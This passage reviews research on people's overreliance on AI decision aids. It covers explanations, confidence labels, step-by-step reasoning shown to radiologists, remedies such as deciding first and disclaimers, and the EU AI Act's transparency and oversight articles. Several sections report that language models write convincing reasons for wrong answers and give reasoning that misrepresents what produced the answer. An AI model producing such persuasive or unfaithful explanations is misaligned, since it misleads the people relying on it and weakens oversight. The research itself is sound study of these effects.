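Studies can also define overreliance differently. When a person's first answer is wrong, the aid gives the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the traditional definition counts this as overreliance, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. In the worked example without explanations, the traditional definition finds ten cases of overreliance and theirs finds two. The traditional count is useful for finding out how many wrong answers get through, and the narrower one for finding out how many the aid caused. Even the narrower count may miss some of the aid's influence, because a person who might have reconsidered can stop looking once the aid agrees.

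Combined scores can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, although people became no better at telling right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, people can raise such a score just by agreeing more often.

### Fifty biographies in a row

In many experiments, people make 20 to 50 similar decisions in one sitting, which may itself make them careless. To test this, Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer each time and was wrong once in every block of five biographies, so the researchers could track overreliance as the series went on.

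Agreement with the AI rose by about 11 percentage points over the series. Overreliance also rose in most conditions, by about 13 points, and people spent less time on each biography. For those who did all 50 in one session, the fitted time fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Practice may explain some of the faster pace, but practice alone should not make people accept more wrong answers.

If fatigue were responsible, shorter sessions should reduce overreliance. To test this, about half of the participants did the biographies in ten sessions at least an hour apart. Their overreliance was no lower, and by one analysis it was higher. However, many found the repeated sessions annoying, so spreading out the work may not have made it less tiring. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it, however the work is arranged, in which case the rise would be relevant to ordinary use as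 well. The experiment had too few participants to distinguish between these explanations.

A long series of cases is a bigger problem for estimates of how common overreliance is than for comparisons between people with and without explanations, since both do the same number of cases. It could still distort the comparison if tired people stop reading explanations but are still reassured by them. In the group with short sessions, overreliance rose over the series among people who saw explanations and fell slightly among those who did not, but this result is based on very few people.

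The right length for a series of cases depends on the work it is meant to represent. Fifty cases in a row may be realistic for someone who screens X-rays all day, but not for a manager who hires three people a year. Researchers have also done little to check their laboratory results against ordinary work. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed.

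## Language models that explain their own answers, since 2023

Many of the explanations in these experiments came from a method separate from the aid, such as feature importance. Large language models have changed this since about 2023 by writing the reasons for their own advice, on almost any subject and usually without being asked.

Afroogh and colleagues call these reasons self-explanations. Unlike a feature-importance chart, which may be inaccurate but comes from measuring how the model behaves, a self-explanation is more text from the same model, and it can support whatever answer comes before it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct. It wrote a paragraph of supporting detail for all 12, and only three contradicted themselves. A good argument from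 such a model is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest two possible causes. Developers train models on people's ratings of responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may reward explanations for being convincing. Models also write one piece of text at a time, so after stating an answer, a model may continue with whatever fits it best.

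The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent prose makes the bias worse, though it plausibly could. Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of an explanation's length.

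### How sure the model is, and how sure its readers are

Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers used the probability each model assigned to its chosen option as its confidence. GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers then showed it its own answer and used the probability it gave to the answer being true. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each judged 40 answers.

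The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the models assigned higher confidence to the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure for people who read the models' ordinary explanations was 59 or 60 percent. The models' confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that readers could not get from the explanations.

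People were also less well calibrated than the models. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by sorting answers into bands according to how confident people were, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in a band and *N* is the total. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in 80 answers, of which 60 percent are right, and 50 percent confident in 20 answers, of which 50 percent are right. Their calibration error is 0.8 × 30, or 24 percentage points.

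On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by overestimating the models. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence. The models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right, so someone used to easier questions would expect too much. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

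In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest responses had no explanation, only an answer and a statement such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong. People scored 54 percent on this ability with long explanations and 57 percent with none, on a measure where guessing scores 50 percent.

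People had less confidence in an answer when the model wrote that it was not sure. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two agreed. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at recognising wrong answers. However, nobody in the experiment used such a model, and people might read "I am sure" differently after learning that it was usually justified.

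Better recognition did not improve decisions, because people's own answers were no more accurate than the model's. When they changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. The online workers who predicted incomes for Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

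Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those.

They then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", an invented language model whose responses the researchers had prepared with real ones. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The share of people who gave the same answer as Theta was as follows:

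| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with bare answers more often when those answers were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so many participants would have given Theta's wrong answers without help. The right-hand column therefore overstates how much people relied on Theta, but comparing the rows still shows what explanations and sources added.

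Explanations raised people's agreement with Theta from about 70 to 79 percent when it was right and from 73 to 80 percent when it was wrong, averaged over answers with and without sources. Providing sources alone was the only addition that helped in both cases, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.

Yet people opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still got the question right only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people are probably more likely to open sources, which may explain part of this gap.

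The sources were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers without any. Someone who judges answers this way could easily accept a wrong answer with a fake source. Kim and colleagues cite other research in which popular systems often made claims that their sources did not support, and sometimes invented the sources.

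People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed with 69.7 percent of such answers, compared with 83.3 percent of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One response contained the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. Only three explanations contained contradictions, each for a different question, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

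### Evidence from the question itself

The people in these two studies mostly knew little about the questions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players, who competed in nine teams with help from 16 AI systems built on language models. For some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer together. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system described the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93 percent confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen, with 87 percent confidence.

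Over 1,440 decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. A team that always picked the better of its two AI systems, but never used its own knowledge, would have scored 77.6 percent. The people and the AI systems therefore did better together than either did alone, which was rare in the earlier experiments.

Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The players had the question in front of them, so they could check such an explanation. However, Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have differed in other ways.

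The researchers also examined 57 features of the explanations to see which went with correct answers and which went with the answers teams chose. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were strong signs that an answer was correct. Teams' choices followed features that were more superficial, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. Use of evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both correctness and teams' choices.

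When the teams started with the right answer, they switched to a wrong one only 1.7 percent of the time, or in roughly ten decisions. The rate exceeded 10 percent when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer. These rates exclude the cases where the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it, which made up about half of the total. In those cases, teams adopted an AI answer 96 percent of the time, and the AI was wrong in about a quarter of them. Even experts may have little choice but to defer to the AI when they don't know the answer.

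A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund may assume that the airline stands behind the answer, and has little reason to check a plausible answer against the rest of the website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews what is known about people who receive invented facts from such systems.

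Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps: doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but only two examined doubt. If people accept a wrong answer, a study that measures only reliance can't show whether they never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. These failures need different remedies. For example, citing sources makes an answer easier to check but doesn't help a person who sees no need to check it.

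Direct studies of advisers run by real organisations are also rare, so Blanchard and colleagues drew mostly on experiments with quizzes, product searches and simulated advice. In one of these, people who searched for products with a language model reported a more satisfying experience than people who used ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. An organisation that judged its chatbot by customer satisfaction could therefore miss a decline in the accuracy of customers' decisions.

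### Good reasons for wrong diagnoses

Radiologists can compare a model's reasons with the scan. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study published by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases. Some suggestions came from GPT-5, which was given radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76 percent of the time. Others came from GPT-4o, which was given the images and was right 27 percent of the time. Both models wrote a rationale for each suggestion.

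Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). For example, a reader who would otherwise reject 20 percent of correct suggestions and accept 40 percent of incorrect ones would instead reject about 16 percent and accept about 53 percent.

In one case, a patient had a tumour of the membrane around the lung, and the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a different cancer. Its rationale described the position of the mass and its appearance on the scan, and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

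Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. This supports the idea that people need knowledge of their own to resist a good argument for a wrong answer. But the researchers did not control the quality of the rationales. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier both to argue for and to believe, so readers might have accepted some of these suggestions even without a rationale.

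### Reasoning on display

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and many products show this text to users. Unlike a justification written afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, because the model's later output depends on what it has already written. It may still be an incomplete or inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a doctor mentions in a question that she suspects pneumonia, and the model writes a page about the X-ray, without mentioning her suspicion, before diagnosing pneumonia. To find out whether her remark influenced the diagnosis, a researcher could delete it and ask again. If the diagnosis changes, the remark mattered and the reasoning was unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresented what produced the answer.

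Research that Kim and colleagues cite found that language models' explanations are often unfaithful and that people can easily get models to rationalise false information. In their own experiment, for example, Kim and colleagues supplied the answers and asked the model only for reasons, so the explanations could not describe how the model had arrived at those answers. Participants had no way to tell this from the text.

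Users often take a language model's explanations of its own answers at face value. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses described somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions to math problems convinced some of them, and cited sources convinced others. Another participant pointed out that the explanations described how a normal person would reach the answer.

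As Fok and Weld argued, an explanation can help someone check an answer even if it is unfaithful. Faithfulness matters more when the user can't check the answer and wants to know whether the model relied on something it shouldn't have, such as a doctor's guess.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how step-by-step reasoning affects users in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to write this reasoning, so the result may not carry over to models trained to reason at length before they answer.

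Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed 30.4 percent of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. They followed 25.0 or 30.6 percent of the wrong plain diagnoses, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. So the reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice than a plain diagnosis did. They did much worse with the list, following its first diagnosis 63 to 80 percent of the time when that diagnosis was wrong.

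Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant effect among cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison used fewer cases, so it could have missed a real benefit.

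*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Six radiologists diagnosed patients from 500 written reports of brain scans, first alone and then, at least six weeks later, with the model's diagnoses and reasoning. This design can measure how much the model helps overall, but it can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the diagnoses. That would require a third session or another group in which radiologists saw only the model's diagnoses.

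### Fewer errors, but harder ones to catch

Language models have become much more accurate since most of these experiments, but each remaining error may be harder to catch, partly because users check less. Researchers have measured this effect with older kinds of automation, as in the flight simulations where people often missed a single failure after a long run of success. For language models, the effect is still largely an inference. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, though a survey can't show which caused the other.

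An experiment with mammograms suggests how far an aid that starts well can mislead people. *Augmentation or erosion* describes how 27 radiologists saw suggestions that appeared to come from an AI but did not. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The experiment does not show how much the good start contributed, because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first.

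The remaining errors may also be ones that people would make themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who could see an AI's suggestions made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9 percent of the consultations where it was wrong. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestions did so in 40.4 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. A doctor who has independently made the same mistake sees the same diagnosis from the AI and has no reason to look again.

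It is an inference that such errors make up a growing share as models improve. The reasoning is that developers and users notice obvious errors most easily, so these are likely to disappear first. In the following invented example, each model gives 1,000 answers, and users catch 90 percent of obvious errors and 20 percent of subtle ones:

| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious errors | 60 | 6 |
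| Subtle errors | 40 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 62 | 11 |
| Errors missed | 38 | 25 |
| Share of errors caught | 62% | 32% |

Users of the newer model catch half the share of errors that users of the older model catch, even though they are just as careful and skilled. If they also began to check less, that share would fall further.

People who rely on language models could also lose skill. Koch describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students in which those who practised with a basic version of GPT-4 did 48 percent better than students without AI during practice, but 17 percent worse on a later test taken without it. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided this harm. The experiment measured how well students solved problems, so any loss in their ability to catch a model's errors is an inference.

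Higher model accuracy can also change which design looks best. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to an answer with sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the explanation would improve average accuracy whenever the model was right more than 57 percent of the time. With a model that is right 90 percent of the time, people would average about 74 percent with the explanation and 69 percent without it. A designer who went by the average would include the explanation, but people would then reject 23 percent of the wrong answers instead of 32 percent.

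A more accurate model can still leave users better off when they catch a smaller share of its errors. In the invented example, users miss 25 errors with the newer model and 38 with the older one. They lose that advantage if they respond to the newer model's accuracy by asking it many more questions. With 2,000 questions instead of 1,000, they would miss about 49 errors.

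## Attempts since 2021 to reduce overreliance, and what the law asks

A remedy can reduce overreliance just by making people more cautious. We can check whether it also improves their judgement by subtracting the share of wrong advice they accept from the share of right advice they accept. If a warning lowers acceptance of right advice from 80 to 65 percent and of wrong advice from 60 to 45 percent, the gap stays at 20 points and people's judgement has not improved. The gap is a cruder measure than sensitivity, but it is easy to calculate from most published results.

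### Making people think before they accept advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of whether an aid is any good. They borrowed a remedy from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", known as cognitive forcing functions, interrupt doctors' quick judgements.

In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained its suggestions. It picked the right ingredient to remove in three quarters of the meals. Some workers saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The results below are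 for the meals where the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing undid less than half the harm that wrong suggestions caused. Across all meals, workers removed the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it. Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 percent. The difference between how often workers accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice therefore grew from roughly 8 percentage points to 19, which suggests that forcing did more than make them reluctant to accept advice.

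However, the AI's errors were unusually easy to catch. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, and when it was wrong, the list left out the one highest in carbohydrates, which anyone could notice by comparing the list with the picture. The experiment also doesn't show that forcing made people read the explanations, since every forcing design included them. Workers may just have had time to think of their own answers.

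Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between reducing overreliance and pleasing users. On five-point scales, workers rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simpler designs (2.95 versus 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs a little less (3.72 versus 3.91) and were less keen to use them often (3.62 versus 3.78), but neither of the last two differences was statistically significant. Comparing individuals gives better evidence for a trade-off, since workers who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

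The researchers also asked people how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients removed from 8 to 29 percent among people high in this trait and from 9 to 26 percent among those low in it. A difference appeared only when workers also had to choose the best replacement. Their success rate rose from 2 to 11 percent in the high group and from 3 to 6 percent in the low group, where the gain was not significant. The two gains differ by about one and a half standard errors, so it is plausible but far from certain that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard.

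### Deciding first

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three forcing designs together and found no significant differences between them, so their result does not show that deciding first works by itself. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested whether it does in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026). They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each person read about the grades, family background and tuition payments of 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI made a prediction for every student and was right about 11 of them. Roughly half the participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and half of each group also saw explanations.

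The researchers found that deciding first increased overreliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. Someone who would otherwise accept 40 percent of the wrong predictions would accept about 51 percent. Agreement with the AI over all 15 students rose much less, and not by a statistically significant amount, so deciding first seems to have made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

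Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's view of it. A wrong prediction may also have seemed to confirm a wrong first answer. The explanations could not have exposed an error, because they always listed the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction.

Earlier results were mixed. Deciding first seemed to help in the apartment experiments but did not protect the Chinese medical students. Spillner and colleagues mention a study of veterinary radiologists who agreed with an AI less often when they decided first, but agreeing less often does not mean they judged better.

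Spillner and colleagues recommend deciding first mainly as a research tool, and suggest that showing advice immediately may suit real applications better. A single experiment with four wrong predictions and imaginary stakes only weakly supports that recommendation, but it is a good reason not to assume that deciding first is a safe default.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and unstated answers

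*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies for overreliance on language models. The 400 participants each answered two difficult questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice and chose at random which to show.

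A control group saw ordinary advice. The other groups saw one of these changes:

- a sentence at the end reminding them to verify the information
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it.

On the law school questions, the disclaimer helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The highlighting and the unstated answers led people to reject more wrong advice, but also tended to make them accept less right advice. On the jar task, none of the remedies improved appropriate reliance. People who had to work out the answer themselves rejected more bad advice, but by one measure they also ignored more good advice, and they took considerably longer.

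Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. Caution alone can raise this ratio. Someone who follows 60 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.5. If they become more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong, they might follow 43 percent and 25 percent, which raises the ratio to 1.7. A higher ratio is therefore good evidence of better judgement only when people also follow right advice at least as often as before, as they did with the disclaimer.

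The disclaimer's success may still have been luck. Testing three remedies on two tasks gives six comparisons. If these were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one looking significant even if no remedy worked. There were also only two law school questions, and no remedy significantly changed how many of them people got right. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36 percent before the advice to 46 percent after it. It would have reached 62 percent if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

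Other evidence on general warnings is less favourable. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students were as ready to take diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with its standard warning that it can make mistakes as without it. In another study, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Bo and colleagues themselves expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as users get used to it.

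A more demanding approach has the AI ask people questions that make them reflect on its advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tried this in a meal-planning task for people with diabetes and found no significant gain in accuracy. Only 18 people saw the questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

All these remedies treat every user alike, although some people need to trust an aid less and others more. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) adapted the AI's advice to each user's current level of trust. For each of 30 problems, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

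These ratings predicted whether people accepted the AI's advice. When doctors had high trust in the AI, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

The adaptive system added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when a user's last trust rating was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when the rating was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason report that this reduced inappropriate reliance by 9 to 38 percent at moments of low trust and by 19 to 36 percent at moments of high trust. It is unclear from the paper whether these are relative changes or percentage points.

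Their final experiment is easier to interpret. Sixty people answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1, and half of them had the adaptive version. At moments of low or high trust, the results were:

| | Ordinary advice | Adaptive advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
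| Total inappropriate reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The total is the share of right advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice that they accepted, counting only problems where they had first disagreed with the AI. It therefore falls only if the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice grows. That gap grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points, so the adaptive version improved people's judgement as well as their willingness to accept or reject advice.

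Showing the same explanations all the time helped less, and sometimes did harm. People with high trust also relied less on wrong advice when they simply had to wait ten seconds before deciding. This makes it harder to attribute the benefit to the explanations, because people who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait, for 15 seconds. However, waiting is unlikely to account for the whole benefit, because a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help people with low trust.

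Comparing moments of low trust in the two groups can mislead. Trust develops differently once people have seen different advice, so the low-trust moments may involve different people and different questions. Comparing the groups on all the problems avoids this, and the adaptive version still did better in almost every case, but by less.

The method also requires information that most aids do not have. Participants rated their trust after every problem, and the researchers were poor at identifying moments of low or high trust when they tried to estimate it from behaviour instead. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, which a doctor or a loan officer may never do. A company could also use the technique to win over doubtful customers without warning trusting ones, a kind of misuse that Srinivasan and Thomason warn against.

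### Telling people where an aid is weak

Developers can describe where the aid tends to fail instead of monitoring the user. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained one model to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and a second model to predict when the first would be wrong. The second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics. Users could see how often the first model was right about similar people, next to its overall accuracy of 80 percent.

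The researchers gave 272 people 40 predictions to make, some with no AI and the rest with different amounts of information about it. Average scores were 78.0 percent with no AI, 79.0 percent with the AI's predictions alone, and 79.6 percent when people also knew its overall accuracy. The average was 81.5 percent when people knew the AI's accuracy for similar people, and 82.5 percent when they knew its confidence in each prediction. People with either kind of case-by-case information did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 80 percent.

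The gain came mainly from people accepting right advice. When the AI was right, people who saw its accuracy for similar people had more than twice the odds of following it, compared with people who saw only its predictions. When the AI was wrong, seeing the accuracy score made little difference overall, because two opposite effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers had chosen the wrong predictions so that half came with a low score, which made people less likely to follow them, and half with a misleadingly high score, which made people more likely to follow them. By the study's estimates, someone who would otherwise follow 70 percent of the wrong predictions would follow about 56 percent of those with a low score and 81 percent of those with a high one.

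Disclosing weaknesses therefore reduces overreliance only to the extent that the disclosure identifies the errors. That is hard, since the second model distinguished the first model's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Behzad and colleagues argue that showing the model's accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing its confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

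Written descriptions of an aid's weaknesses may be more useful when its errors follow a pattern people can recognise. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect errors and rely on it appropriately in three areas. Blanchard's group considers such targeted information more promising than general warnings, though the evidence is limited.

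### When the confidence score is wrong

Confidence displays helped pilots in icing conditions because low confidence usually meant the advice was wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues examined what happens when the display is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Each person answered a puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right half the time.

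For eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the AI's answer, showing high confidence when the AI was right and low confidence when it was wrong. Accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice. For seven puzzles, the label was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People followed wrong answers labelled high confidence and rejected right answers labelled low confidence.

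Fregosi and colleagues call the first set of labels "calibrated", but calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy over many cases. A perfectly calibrated aid that is 70 percent confident in each of ten answers should get three wrong, and this experiment would count those three as "miscalibrated". The experiment came closer to testing whether each label matched the correctness of its particular answer. The two sets also contained different puzzles, shown to everyone in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference.

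The result still shows how readily people follow a confidence label, even when nobody has told them how reliable it is. They rated the AI's help almost as useful when the label was misleading as when it fitted, with averages of 2.09 and 2.21 on a four-point scale. Ratings differed more between high-confidence labels, which averaged 2.48, and low-confidence labels, which averaged 1.87. A user who judges an aid by its stated confidence would have had little reason to doubt the 100 percent match in Reno.

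Some researchers have tried exaggerating an AI's confidence on purpose. Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that this sometimes made users more accurate. It can help when people would otherwise reject too much correct advice, but users then have no way to tell when they should doubt the AI.

### Splitting advice by its source

An aid that combines several kinds of data could also show what it concluded from each, so that a conflict between them would act as a warning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the aid judged used-car prices from photographs and from technical specifications. Showing these separate judgements made people follow its overall advice more, and dividing the cases by whether the two judgements agreed shows where this happened:

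| The two judgements | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed, not shown | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, not shown | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the judgements agree reassured people, but seeing them disagree made almost no difference. When the judgements agreed, showing them did not widen the gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice (5 points, compared with 8 before).

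The agreement should not have reassured anyone, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its two judgements agreed. Both judgements also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice.

In other systems, disagreement may be a real sign of error, but this experiment can't show whether people would learn to use it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests showing the separate judgements only when they conflict and telling people what a conflict means for the aid's reliability. That would remove the false reassurance, but the experiment did not test it.

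### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many decision aids, such as systems that rank job applicants, score credit or help diagnose patients. Two of the Act's articles deal with the problems seen in these experiments.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output and how the system performs for particular groups of people.

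Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

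Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The current dates depend on what EU lawmakers did with that proposal, and can be checked in the consolidated text of the Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

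Article 13 is meant to ensure that operators get accurate information, and Articles 13 and 14 both help them understand it. The Act then relies on the last step of the transparency assumption, that people who understand a system and have the power to override it will do so when it is wrong. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch or requires providers to measure the share they catch.

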